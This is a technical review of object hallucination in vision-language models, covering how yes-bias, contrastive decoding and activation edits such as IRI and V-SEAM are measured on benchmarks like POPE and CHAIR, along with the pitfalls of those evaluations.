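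CLIP accepted only 12%, which Thube takes as evidence that training chat models to be agreeable makes them worse at rejecting false statements. But the comparison is uneven, because CLIP chose the better match from two statements while LLaVA judged one statement at a time. A model with a strong bias towards answering "TRUE" could fail at judging single statements and still do well at choosing between two.

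Thube then looked for activations that could correct LLaVA's answers, using two runs with the same picture. The model correctly rejected a false statement in the first run and accepted a different false statement in the second. Copying single activations from the first run into the second corrected the answer in about 23% of 420 attempts. Copying activations from attention blocks worked better than copying them from MLP blocks, and only a few attention heads had much effect.

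A successful repair doesn't show that these heads carried visual evidence. The run that supplied the activation was already heading towards "FALSE", so the patch may have transferred that answer. It is also unclear where the heads are. Thube refers to "mid-to-late cross-attention layers", but LLaVA-1.5 has no cross-attention layers, and a chart labels the most effective layers 7 and 8, which would be early in a 32-layer model.

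In July 2026, one researcher posted an experiment on an online forum that supports the idea of a general bias towards "Yes". It is unreviewed work on a single model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, with 39 main pictures and 13 kinds of object. The researcher used the Jacobian lens, a method from Anthropic for reading hidden states as words. Unlike the logit lens, it first estimates what a hidden state $h^l$ will contribute by the end of the model. Leaving out normalisation, the two are

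$$\text{logit lens} = W_U\, h^l \qquad\qquad \text{Jacobian lens} = W_U\, \bar{J}_l\, h^l$$

A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives that describes how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. $\bar{J}_l$ is the Jacobian from layer $l$ to the end of the model, averaged over many inputs. A word scores highly if the hidden state tends to make it more likely in the output, either immediately or later.

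LLaVA answered "Yes" to all 39 questions about an absent object, such as a lamp, and to all 39 about a present one. The researcher then ranked the object's name among the 32,000 words in the vocabulary by its Jacobian-lens score at the image tokens, with 1 as the highest rank.

| Object | Median rank of its name |
|---|---|
| Present in the picture | 16 |
| Absent, but named in the question | 111 |
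| Absent and not named | 430 |

The image tokens therefore differed between present and absent objects even though the answers didn't. The logit lens showed the same difference. When the researcher asked which of two objects was in the picture, "a lamp or a dog", LLaVA chose correctly in 75 of 78 trials. It could use the visual evidence for this question, which suggests the yes/no format was the problem.

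In the yes/no questions, the preference for "Yes" began to rise around layer 13 and peaked around layer 20, with almost the same curve for present and absent objects. A fixed reduction in the "Yes" logit can separate the two cases only if the curves end at different heights. If "Yes" leads "No" by 2.0 for a present object and 1.8 for an absent one, subtracting 1.9 from the "Yes" logit would correct the false answer and keep the true one, but subtracting 2.1 would make the model answer "No" for both. An edit that reduces a general bias therefore needs testing on present objects as well as absent ones.

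The researcher also tested whether the directions found by the lens affect the output. Swapping the "dog" and "cat" directions in a picture of a Dalmatian made the model describe a cat with black and white spots, while swapping the directions for two unrelated words had no effect. This shows that the directions can change what the model says about a visible animal, but not whether they can remove a hallucinated lamp.

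The forum result may not apply to ordinary use of LLaVA. The researcher put the question before the picture, so the image tokens could take information from the word "lamp". This probably explains why naming an absent object raised its rank. The unusual order might also have strengthened the bias. On POPE, LLaVA-1.5-7B does far better than a model that always answers "Yes". A lamp in a picture of a dog is also easier to rule out than a mouse beside a laptop.

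A model can give confident answers about an image even when it hasn't been given one, so a confident answer is weak evidence that the model used the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) reports that probes can detect this behaviour in the hidden states and separate it into two mechanisms.

### How real objects can lead to false ones

An earlier explanation is that objects in the picture lead the model to add others that often accompany them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Who Brings the Frisbee*, studied this in two models, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2. In one example, InstructBLIP captioned a picture of a boy in a grassy field as if he had a frisbee, which he didn't.

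Trees, water, roads and beaches were among the correctly named things that appeared most often in captions that also named objects that weren't in the photograph. These counts alone don't show that trees cause hallucinations, since trees are also common in photographs where the model makes no mistake.

Huang and colleagues therefore changed the pictures and prompts. In one test they pasted a small rabbit into the corner. In another they removed the object most associated with hallucinations and filled in the background. They also tried telling the model which of the objects in its previous caption were absent. These are the results for InstructBLIP:

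| Change | AMBER captions with a false object | COCO captions with a false object | Real COCO objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 58.6% | 73.1% |
| Rabbit pasted into the corner | 27.2% | 40.4% | 68.5% |
| Associated object removed | 46.2% | 48.8% | 75.9% |
| Model told which objects are absent | 20.0% | 21.6% | 61.7% |

Removing the associated object increased hallucinations on AMBER, and mPLUG-Owl2 showed a similar increase. If that object had been the main cause, removing it should have reduced hallucinations on both datasets. Huang and colleagues suggest that traces of the removed object may have caused new errors. The rabbit worked better, but it also led the model to mention fewer real objects, so the captions may have covered less of the scene.

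The kind of object pasted in did make a difference. Without any pasting, 60.2% of mPLUG-Owl2's COCO captions contained a false object. Pasting in a related object reduced this to 55.4%, and pasting in an unrelated one, such as a bird in a kitchen, reduced it to 44.8%. This is better evidence that the scene influences which objects the model invents, but it doesn't show where in the model that happens.

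Each word in a caption depends on the words already written, which adds a source of error that single-word answers lack. Huang and colleagues found that false objects often appear together. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisER*, argue that a false object can gain support from the scene, from nearby visual details or from the earlier text. Their detector therefore compares an object's support from the image with its support from the text so far. When a false object follows from an earlier mistake, correcting that mistake may prevent it more easily than changing the image tokens.

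### Why a wrong colour may differ from a false object

The banana and strawberry results may not apply to the mouse on the desk. In both cases, the model seems to prefer what it expects over what the picture contains, but the evidence for the correct answer has a different form.

The image tokens that cover a blue banana give the model direct evidence for the word "blue". Strengthening those tokens should make "blue" more likely relative to "yellow". But a missing mouse has no tokens of its own. To answer "No" when asked whether there is a mouse, the model has to find that none of the image tokens provides enough evidence for one. Strengthening all of them could make the model more likely to wrongly answer "Yes" if a patch contains a shadow that resembles a mouse.

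The expectation may also differ. Lietzow and colleagues asked directly for the usual colour of a strawberry, which is a fact the model can recall. The expectation of a mouse comes from how often mice accompany laptops, and a "Yes" could also come from a bias towards that answer that has nothing to do with mice. The heads that recall "red" may not be the ones that favour "Yes". The unusual scenes, such as the snowplough, don't settle this, because each contains a visible alternative to the expected answer.

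Missing parts are a closer comparison. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) reports that VLMs often describe an essential part of an object as visible after someone has removed that part from the picture. As with the mouse, the correct answer depends on something being absent, but the rest of the object gives stronger visual evidence that the part should be there than a desk gives for a mouse.

The conflict studies therefore can't identify which components lead a model to name an absent object. Doing so requires tracing the false answers. Liu and colleagues did this by comparing correct and hallucinated answers, and other researchers have looked for the attention heads responsible for errors caused by misleading prompts.

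## How to measure whether an edit reduced hallucination

An edit can raise a model's score on a hallucination benchmark without improving how the model uses the image. It may make the model more likely to answer "No" to yes/no questions, or to mention fewer objects in captions. Both changes remove some hallucinated objects, but they also make the model deny or omit objects that are in the image.

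### An edit that only makes "No" more likely

Suppose a model answers 100 POPE questions, 50 about objects in the picture and 50 about absent ones. An edit subtracts the same constant from the "Yes" logit on every question. POPE's main score is F1, which is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. The numbers below are invented.

| Invented example | No edit | Small constant | Larger constant |
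|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects found | 45 | 40 | 33 |
| Real objects missed | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| False "Yes" answers | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| Absent objects denied | 35 | 43 | 47 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 83% | 80% |
| F1 | 81.8% | 82.5% | 76.7% |
| Share of "Yes" answers | 60% | 47% | 36% |

The small constant raises accuracy by three points because it corrects eight false "Yes" answers and makes the model miss only five more real objects. With the larger constant, accuracy is the same as before the edit, but a paper that reported only false "Yes" answers could claim an 80% reduction.

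Neither constant helps the model tell present objects from absent ones. The AUROC of the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits measures this ability. It is the probability that the difference is larger for a random question about a present object than for one about an absent object. A constant shifts this difference equally for every question, so the AUROC doesn't change. Researchers can also compare an edit with a constant that produces the same number of false "Yes" answers. If the edited model correctly identifies more present objects than the model with the constant does, the edit has an effect that a constant can't produce.

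*CAST* (2026), a method that steers a model's attention to the image, shows a similar pattern in real data. On POPE's popular split, it reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's false "Yes" answers from 274 to 120 but increased missed objects from 140 to 223, so accuracy rose from 86.2% to 88.6%. The counts support the paper's claim that the method reduces a bias towards "Yes", but they don't show how much of the gain a constant shift towards "No" would have given.

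Several papers report answer bias separately. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) subtracts 50 from the percentage of "Yes" answers, so that zero means a balanced model, and also gives the share of absent objects that the model correctly denies. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports a "yes-ratio gap" alongside accuracy. These figures help explain a change in accuracy, but balance alone proves little, because a model that guessed "Yes" or "No" with equal probability would also be balanced.

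### Contrastive decoding and the shift towards "Yes"

Contrastive decoding is a popular family of methods that adjust a model's output scores rather than its activations. The model runs twice, once on the normal input and once on an input that is meant to make hallucination more likely. The new score of each possible word $w$ is

$$\ell_{\text{new}}(w) = \ell(w) + \alpha\,[\ell(w) - \ell'(w)]$$

where $\ell$ is the logit from the normal run, $\ell'$ is the logit from the second run and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the picture in the second run. Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only image tokens that receive little attention. If the weakened picture makes the model fall back on habit and favour "mouse", the subtraction should make "mouse" less likely.

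*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) argues that on POPE, subtracting the scores for a noisy picture made LLaVA-1.5-7B more likely to answer "Yes" for the normal picture, because the model mostly answered "No" when pictures were noisy.

| POPE split | Result for LLaVA-1.5-7B | Ordinary decoding | VCD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO random | Accuracy | 87.1% | 88.6% | 87.9% |
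| COCO random | Share of "Yes" answers | 39.2% | 46.4% | 42.3% |
| GQA adversarial | Accuracy | 80.9% | 78.0% | 79.9% |
| GQA adversarial | Share of "Yes" answers | 54.0% | 63.3% | 57.8% |

Both methods helped where the model had answered "Yes" too rarely and hurt where it had answered "Yes" too often. Yin and colleagues also tried two sham methods that add no visual information. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changed the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" were close. On the COCO random split, the second sham reached 89.6% accuracy, a point more than VCD. On the adversarial split, it left accuracy unchanged at 83.6%, while VCD lowered it to 81.9%.

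The way a model picks its answer also affects the measurement. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely word, while sampling draws a word at random according to the probabilities. Contrastive methods also exclude any word whose probability is below a fraction $\beta$ of the top word's. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, the model is asked about a phone that isn't in the image, and it gives "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. With the common setting $\beta = 0.1$, the cut-off is 9.12%, so sampling can no longer produce the wrong answer.

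Yin and colleagues applied this exclusion rule alone to three models on three GQA splits, and accuracy rose by 1.2 to 1.6 points. VCD gained 1.3 to 2.8 points and beat the rule alone in all nine comparisons. The rule matched or beat SID and a third method, instruction contrastive decoding (ICD), in 17 of 18 comparisons. Yin and colleagues conclude that the rule accounts for nearly all the gains from contrastive decoding, which is too strong a claim for VCD.

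Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, found that VCD raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's log-odds of "Yes" by an average of 3.32 when the model wrongly answered "Yes" and 3.60 when "Yes" was right. Because these increases are so similar, VCD acts much like a constant added to the log-odds. Using the best single constant for all 9,000 questions gave 86.86% accuracy, higher than greedy decoding (85.49%), VCD, SID and ICD.

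The comparison favours the constant, because Bendre and colleagues chose it using the same questions they used for scoring but left $\alpha$ at 1 for the contrastive methods. A smaller $\alpha$ would have shrunk VCD's shift and might have closed the gap. If so, the gain would still depend on the size of the shift and not on what is in the picture.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, found that the criticism doesn't fit every contrastive method equally well.

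| Method | Real objects found | False "Yes" to absent objects | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 74.36% | 8.11% | 83.12% |
| VCD | 76.64% | 10.36% | 83.14% |
| SID | 78.31% | 8.91% | 84.70% |
| ICD | 72.91% | 7.02% | 82.94% |
| AvisC | 76.02% | 7.04% | 84.49% |

AvisC, which uses attention to choose the image tokens for its second run, improved both kinds of answer by only one or two points, but no constant can improve both. Chen and colleagues attribute SID's higher accuracy to a "Yes" bias. That explanation is less clear, because SID's rate of finding real objects rose about five times as much as its rate of false "Yes" answers, and they don't compare SID with a constant that has the same effect on false answers.

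Their own benchmark avoids the problem by using five object names for each of 2,000 COCO pictures instead of yes/no questions. It measures whether a method raises the scores of objects that are present more than the scores of absent ones. A general preference for "Yes" can't affect the result, so this kind of test would also suit edits to activations.

### Wrong labels in POPE

Even the four counts can mislead if the answer key is wrong. POPE takes its answers from COCO's labels, and in *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 pictures. Of the questions labelled "Yes" in POPE, 9.3% had the wrong label and 13.8% were ambiguous. Of those labelled "No", 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. COCO's annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle in one picture and missed people in the background in others.

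Neuhaus and Hein corrected the labels, removed the ambiguous questions and scored 17 models again. These are the average F1 scores over the three splits for four of them:

| Model | Original F1 | Original rank | Corrected F1 | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% | 1 | 91.3% | 10 |
| Ovis2-8B | 90.0% | 2 | 94.1% | 3 |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9% | 3 | 94.2% | 1 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% | 12 | 94.1% | 2 |

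InternVL2.5-26B answered "Yes" to 54% of the original questions, compared with 44% for the 78-billion-parameter version. Some of the original labels marked absent objects as present, so the smaller model got credit for wrongly answering "Yes" about them. On the random split, its false "Yes" answers rose from 60 to 111 after the labels were corrected.

An edit that makes "No" more likely has the opposite problem. Each split has about 140 questions labeled "Yes" although the object is absent, so the original labels count a correct "No" as a missed object. Scoring the saved answers with both sets of labels shows this without running the model again. *SpecLook* (2026), a system that decides when a model should look at a picture more closely, rescored 234 answers that POPE had marked wrong. Under the new labels, 137 were right and 41 were excluded as ambiguous.

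The corrected version of POPE is no longer balanced. On the random split, the correct answer is "Yes" for 1,159 questions and "No" for 1,615, so always answering "No" gives 58% accuracy. The correction also doesn't make POPE much harder. *To See or To Please* (2026) found that seven of nine models already exceeded 85% on the original version, which leaves little room to measure improvement from an edit.

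### What CHAIR misses

CHAIR evaluates only the objects a caption mentions, so a model can improve its score by mentioning fewer. If each object has a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others, then 10% of captions with one object contain a false object, compared with $1 - 0.9^7$, or 52%, of captions with seven. The model is equally reliable about each object in both cases.

The results for unedited models in the causal-tracing paper by Li and colleagues show how large this effect can be:

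| Model | Words per caption | Captions with a false object | False object mentions | Real objects mentioned (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.4 | 52.8% | 15.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 5.3 | 2.8% | 3.0% | 31.0% |

Qwen-VL-Chat's captions average five words and omit more than two thirds of the objects, yet the model seems about 19 times as reliable as LLaVA-1.5 when judged by the share of captions that mention a false object. Captions this short also leave little for an edit to correct. Li and colleagues' edit lowered the share from 2.8% to 1.0%, or by fewer than two captions in a hundred.

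The columns above follow the usual definitions of CHAIR, but Li and colleagues print the two formulas the other way round from Jiang and colleagues. They define $C_S$ as the share of object mentions that are false and $C_I$ as the share of captions with a false object. If those formulas were right, more than half of the objects that LLaVA-1.5 mentions would be false, yet only 16% of its captions would contain a false object. Under the usual definitions, the scores are close to those Jiang and colleagues report for the same model, so the error is almost certainly in the printed formulas, not the results. Anyone comparing CHAIR scores between papers should check which definition the numbers fit.

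The prompt can change the score as much as an edit does. In the paper that introduced POPE, Li and colleagues asked the first LLaVA for either "a short caption" or "a brief description". The share of captions that mentioned an object that wasn't in the image rose from 32.7% with the first prompt to 62.7% with the second, and the average length rose from 64 to 91 words.

Matching caption length doesn't remove every effect of style. Chen and colleagues had a model continue captions from two different openings, one with extra adjectives but no extra objects. The descriptive opening raised the share of continuations with a false object from 20.0% to 31.7% at the same length, while the share of object mentions that were false barely changed.

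CHAIR checks only COCO's 80 categories, which include chairs but not lamps, so its score improves if an edit makes the model mention a nonexistent lamp instead of a nonexistent chair. Its hand-written rules for matching words to categories can also cause errors, as *What Makes "Good" Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models?* (2025) notes.

### Judged answers and other abilities

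People or language models can catch errors that a fixed list of objects would miss. Li and colleagues used two such benchmarks to test their edit. In MMHal-Bench, GPT-4 compares the answers to 96 questions with human answers and object labels. In MHumanEval, three people mark the hallucinated parts of 146 responses. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the edit lowered the hallucination rate by 13.3 points according to GPT-4 but by only 5.1 points according to the human annotators. This gap is a reason not to rely on one judge, though it doesn't show that GPT-4 was too lenient, because the two benchmarks use different questions. Judges should not know which responses come from the edited model.

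AMBER combines captions with yes/no questions and doesn't need a language model as a judge. It separates errors about existence, attributes and relations. For the desk picture, the questions might be "Is there a mouse?" (existence), "Is the laptop open?" (attribute) and "Is the cup to the left of the laptop?" (relation). Researchers should report each kind separately, because an edit that weakens the representation of a false mouse might also weaken details of the real laptop.

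An edit can also damage abilities that have little to do with hallucination. MME, which has ten perception tasks and four cognition tasks, is a common check for this damage. Yin and colleagues found that VCD with greedy decoding lowered the perception score from 1,475 to 1,390 and the cognition score from 350 to 295, even though it improved accuracy on some POPE splits.

### Chance, tuning and fair baselines

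Small differences between scores may be due to chance. If a model's accuracy is $p$ on $n$ independent questions, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 86% on 3,000 questions has a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.2 points. A 60% hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench's 96 questions has an interval of about ±10 points.

Questions about the same picture are not independent, so POPE's true confidence interval may be wider than one that assumes they are. Pooling the three splits adds less information than it seems to, because all three contain the same 1,500 questions about present objects. Bendre and colleagues account for this dependence by resampling whole pictures 10,000 times and recalculating the score each time. When a model samples its answers, researchers also need to repeat the test with different random seeds.

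The edited and unedited models answer the same questions, so the answers that changed are the most informative. In the invented example, the small constant corrected eight wrong answers and made five correct ones wrong. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least this uneven would occur 58% of the time. With thousands of questions, a gain of the same proportion would be statistically significant, but it would still come from the model answering "No" more often.

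Researchers can also overestimate an edit's effect by choosing its settings on the test questions. If they try many layers and strengths, the best result will partly reflect luck. Li and colleagues compared several versions of their edit to justify its design. They optimised the strengths for each version on POPE, and they don't mention using separate questions for this tuning. In V-SEAM, Wang and colleagues chose attention heads on GQA and then tested the same heads on POPE, which is a fairer test of whether the choice of heads generalises. An edit based on a trace needs one set of pictures for the trace, another for choosing the strength and a third for the final score.

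The unedited model and competing methods should be set up as carefully as the new edit. Li and colleagues report a baseline of 78.96% for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE's adversarial COCO split, while Yin and colleagues report 83.6% for the same model with greedy decoding. Differences in prompts may contribute, but if the lower figure comes from sampling, switching to greedy decoding would provide part of any gain over it without an edit. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) repeats its comparisons with greedy decoding for this reason. A competing method with a strength setting should get as many trials on the tuning pictures as the new edit.

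### The minimum report for an edit

A paper that claims an edit reduces hallucination should report at least:

- real objects found and missed, absent objects denied and falsely confirmed, and the share of "Yes" answers, before and after the edit
- how many wrong answers the edit corrected and how many right answers it spoiled
- POPE results with both the original and the corrected labels
- a comparison with greedy decoding, with a tuned constant on the "Yes" logit, and with an equally strong edit at random sites
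- both CHAIR scores with their definitions, the prompt, caption length and recall
- separate results for existence, attributes and relations, and at least one test of general ability
- which pictures the researchers used for tracing, tuning and testing, and how many settings they tried for each method
- confidence intervals that treat questions about the same picture as a group

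## Strengthening the located visual signal

Once a trace has found the layers that carry evidence about an object, an obvious edit is to strengthen that evidence. Li and colleagues did this with Intermediate Representation Injection (IRI), which copies outputs from the highest-scoring layers in their own trace into later layers while the model is answering. They suspected that visual detail fades in the deeper layers and that reinforcing it there would prevent some hallucinations. IRI needs no training and does not change the model's weights.

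### How the injection works

Li and colleagues rank the layers by the recovery rate of their attention outputs. The top three become source layers and the top ten become target layers. They do the same for the MLP outputs with a separate ranking. When the model processes a question, IRI stores the last token's attention output at each source layer and adds it, scaled down, to the attention output at every later target layer:

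$$\tilde{a}^{\,l} = a^l + \lambda_a \sum_{k<l} \text{RR}_k \, a^k$$

Here $a^l$ is the target layer's own output, the sum runs over the source layers $k$ that come before it, $\text{RR}_k$ is the recovery rate of layer $k$, and $\lambda_a$ sets the overall strength. IRI then shrinks or stretches the result to its original length:

$$\hat{a}^{\,l} = \tilde{a}^{\,l} \, \frac{\lVert a^l \rVert}{\lVert \tilde{a}^{\,l} \rVert}$$

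The method modifies MLP outputs in the same way, with a separate strength, $\lambda_m$. Li and colleagues set $\lambda_a$ and $\lambda_m$ to 0.26 and 0.16 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0.20 and 0.10 for Qwen-VL-Chat, and 0.15 and 0.08 for LLaVA-NeXT.

Real outputs have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the first entry is evidence for a laptop and the second is everything else. The source output is $(5, 0)$, its recovery rate is 0.5, and the target output is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5.

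1. The scaling factor is $0.26 \times 0.5 = 0.13$, so IRI adds $(0.65, 0)$ and gets $(3.65, 4)$.
2. This vector has length 5.415, so IRI multiplies it by $5 / 5.415 = 0.923$.
3. The new output is $(3.37, 3.69)$.

The evidence for the laptop rose by 12%, and everything else fell by 8%. Because the length is fixed, strengthening one thing always weakens another. If the source and target outputs pointed in the same direction, the last step would undo the injection completely.

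Each layer adds to a running sum, so the source output is already part of the hidden state in all later layers. IRI effectively adds more copies of it. If nine target layers follow the source and each adds 0.13 of a copy, the total is at most 1.17 extra copies before the length corrections, which roughly doubles the source layer's contribution.

A patched run uses activations from a cleaner picture, but IRI uses only those from the user's picture, so it can't supply evidence that the encoder missed.

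### What it gained on benchmarks

Li and colleagues compared IRI with VCD and three other methods that also need no training. OPERA penalises signs of over-trust while searching for the best caption, PAI changes attention heads and the output probabilities, and VTI steers the hidden states in every layer. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Method | Adversarial POPE accuracy | Captions with a false object | False object mentions | Real objects mentioned | Time per output token |
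|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 78.96% | 52.8% | 15.9% | 77.3% | 36.0 ms |
| VCD | 80.88% | 51.0% | 14.9% | 77.2% | 96.8 ms |
| OPERA | 81.24% | 45.6% | 13.1% | 78.5% | 69.5 ms |
| PAI | 83.17% | 38.3% | 12.4% | 76.9% | 93.6 ms |
| VTI | 82.57% | 36.9% | 12.1% | 76.8% | not given |
| IRI | 85.17% | 34.6% | 11.5% | 78.2% | 36.5 ms |

The caption results are encouraging because captions grew from 93.4 to 95.8 words and the share of real objects mentioned rose slightly, so the model didn't achieve them by describing less. IRI adds almost no time, whereas VCD and PAI take more than twice as long per token. IRI's lead over VTI is modest on captions and only about 0.3 points on POPE's random and popular splits, so tracing isn't the only way to find an edit of this kind.

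The POPE gains were much smaller on newer models. Accuracy rose from 88.49% to 89.04% for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 86.67% to 87.69% for InternVL2-8B, on a split that Li and colleagues don't specify. The share of captions with a false object still fell considerably, from 24.8% to 14.2% for Qwen2-VL and from 37.2% to 30.7% for InternVL2. But for Qwen2-VL, the share of object mentions that were false fell only from 7.2% to 6.5%. Shorter captions could make the first share fall much more than the second, and Li and colleagues report neither caption length nor recall for these two models.

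They also tested which parts of IRI matter, tuning the strengths again for each version:

| Version of the edit | Adversarial POPE accuracy, LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|
| Full IRI | 85.17% |
| Attention outputs only | 84.93% |
| MLP outputs only | 85.07% |
| Whole hidden states instead | 84.50% |
| No length correction | 85.07% |

The results in the table suggest that injecting either the attention or the MLP outputs is nearly enough, although Li and colleagues conclude that both play a critical role. On 3,000 questions, leaving out the MLP injection reduces the number of correct answers by seven. Leaving out the attention injection reduces it by three, as does dropping the length correction. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The two injections probably carry much of the same information, which would make sense if the attention blocks bring in the evidence and the MLPs process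 it.

### From present objects to absent ones

Li and colleagues traced "Yes" answers about objects that were in the picture. A hallucination is a "Yes" about an object that isn't there, so it isn't clear why strengthening the same layers should prevent it.

The injection would help with both if the source outputs pushed towards "Yes" for a real laptop and "No" for a missing mouse more reliably than the model's final answer does. Suppose the first entry in the two-number example now represents evidence for a mouse. A source output of $(-5, 0)$ is then evidence against a mouse, and injecting it changes the target from $(3, 4)$ to $(2.53, 4.31)$, which makes "Yes" less likely. But if a shadow looks enough like a mouse to produce a source output of $(5, 0)$, the injection strengthens the hallucination.

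A component that pushed towards "Yes" whatever the picture contained would give the same output in the clean and corrupted runs, so restoring it would do nothing. High-scoring layers must therefore respond to the picture in some way. Finding out which way they push when the object is missing would require a trace of questions about absent objects.

Other work gives reasons to doubt that the outputs are so well behaved. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, split the output of each attention head exactly into a part from the image tokens and a part from the text tokens:

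$$O = O^{\text{vis}} + O^{\text{txt}}$$

Cheng and colleagues describe a conflict within a head, where the image part of its output lowers the score of the current answer while the text part raises it. They call this a hallmark of hallucination. IRI injects the whole output, so in such a head it would amplify the misleading text along with the correct visual evidence. Cheng and colleagues' edit weakens only the text part.

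The problem may be worse in captions. In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang and colleagues found that when LLaVA-1.5-7B names an object in a caption, attention to the text dominates in layers 3 to 19. Li and colleagues traced the strongest attention effects to the middle layers, so much of what IRI amplifies there during captioning could come from the text. Strengthening the visual signal in later layers wouldn't favour real objects either, since hallucinated ones draw similar attention there.

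Comparing the two cases directly is one way to choose components that distinguish them. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* (2026) removes each attention head in turn and measures how much the probabilities of hallucinated words change compared with those of other words. Li and colleagues' recovery rate does not include this comparison.

Their benchmark results do suggest that IRI helps with absent objects. They report accuracy and F1 without the underlying counts, but because half the correct answers on the benchmark are "Yes", we can calculate the rates of correct and false "Yes" answers from these two scores. On adversarial POPE, IRI must have raised the share of real objects that LLaVA-1.5 found from 72.8% to 78.9% and lowered the share of absent objects that it answered "Yes" to from 14.8% to 8.6%. Adding a constant to the "Yes" logit couldn't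 do both, because it would move both rates in the same direction.

The unedited baseline is nearly five points below the one Yin and colleagues got with greedy decoding, so Li and colleagues may have sampled the answers. If they did, an edit could improve both figures just by raising the probability of answers the model already favored. Suppose the model gives "No" a probability of 80% when asked about a mouse that isn't in the image. Sampling then produces a false "Yes" 20% of the time. Doubling the log-odds raises "No" to 94% and cuts the false answers to 6%. The same happens for a laptop that is in the image if "Yes" starts at 80%. With greedy decoding, the model would have answered both questions correctly without any edit.

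IRI's 85.17% is still about 1.5 points above that greedy baseline, so some of the gain may be real. Repeating the test with greedy decoding would show how much. This objection applies less to the caption results, because their 52.8% baseline is close to what other researchers report.

### Rescaling helpful and harmful heads

*V-SEAM* adjusts individual attention heads instead of whole layers, using the scores that Wang and colleagues got by damaging each head in turn. They chose the helpful heads using questions the model got right and the harmful heads using questions it got wrong. Unlike IRI, V-SEAM therefore uses the model's errors to decide what to change.

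For each type of question, Wang and colleagues took the ten most helpful and ten most harmful heads and converted the size $c$ of each head's effect to a number between 0 and 1:

$$\lambda = \frac{c - c_{\min}}{c_{\max} - c_{\min}}$$

They multiplied the outputs of helpful heads by $1 + \lambda$ and those of harmful heads by $1 - \lambda$. This doubles the output of the most helpful head, sets the output of the most harmful one to zero, and leaves the weakest head in each group unchanged.

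They tested the edit on yes/no questions from GQA about objects, attributes and relations. These are the accuracies for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Question type | No edit | Ten random heads removed | Ten harmful heads removed | Both groups rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor objects | 83.80% | 83.13% | 88.58% | 89.77% |
| Animals | 96.45% | 96.36% | 97.01% | 97.10% |
| Vehicles | 90.29% | 90.11% | 92.70% | 92.87% |
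| Colour | 76.13% | 76.00% | 79.73% | 80.27% |
| Material | 78.84% | 78.92% | 83.77% | 85.31% |
| Actions | 88.21% | 88.08% | 92.89% | 93.29% |
| Spatial relations | 77.85% | 77.79% | 85.33% | 88.92% |

Removing random heads made almost no difference, so the choice of heads matters. But removing the harmful heads alone achieved about four fifths of the average gain. Wang and colleagues don't test strengthening the helpful heads alone, so it's unclear how much that adds.

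The harmful heads were also more consistent across tasks. Head 11 in each of layers 29, 30 and 31 was among LLaVA's harmful heads for all seven question types, while the helpful heads varied. Some heads were helpful for some tasks and harmful for others. Head 11 in layer 0, for example, was among the most helpful for all three kinds of object and among the most harmful for both kinds of relation, so strengthening it to detect objects may worsen answers about where they are.

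These GQA scores are probably somewhat too high, because the test included the questions used to choose the heads. When Wang and colleagues chose heads using only 10% of the questions, the gain was about half as large. That test still included the 10%, but most of its questions were new.

The edit also raised accuracy on other benchmarks. On the open-ended object questions in COCO-QA, accuracy rose from 85.15% to 86.40% for LLaVA and from 78.40% to 80.12% for InstructBLIP. On adversarial POPE, editing heads chosen on GQA raised LLaVA's accuracy from 83.5% to 84.3%. That gain came entirely from objects that were present, of which the model found 79.5% instead of 76.7%. Its false "Yes" answers about absent objects must therefore have risen, from 9.7% to about 11%. InstructBLIP showed the same pattern. V-SEAM improves POPE's main scores, but it made object hallucination slightly worse on the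 hardest split.

### Steering and retraining located sites

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* amplifies the visual signal differently, by steering towards the visible colour. Besides the gain in InternVL2, this raised accuracy on the same colour questions from 86.0% to 87.4% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 88.4% to 91.8% in Qwen2-VL. A more selective version used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into many separate features. It raised the 50 features most associated with the visible colour and lowered the 50 most associated with the usual one. In LLaVA-1.5, this corrected six answers and introduced no errors.

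Steering only the last token had no effect, which seems to conflict with IRI, since IRI also changes only that token. Layer depth may explain the difference. The steering worked best in early layers, such as layer 3 or 4, before much of the visual evidence has reached the last token, while IRI acts on layers where that evidence is already arriving.

*Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) also steers attention heads, but selects them by how much their activations differ between clean and noisy pictures. The largest differences were in layer 31, far from the middle layers that Li and colleagues found with noise and patching. The two methods may identify different layers because a large change in activation doesn't necessarily affect the answer.

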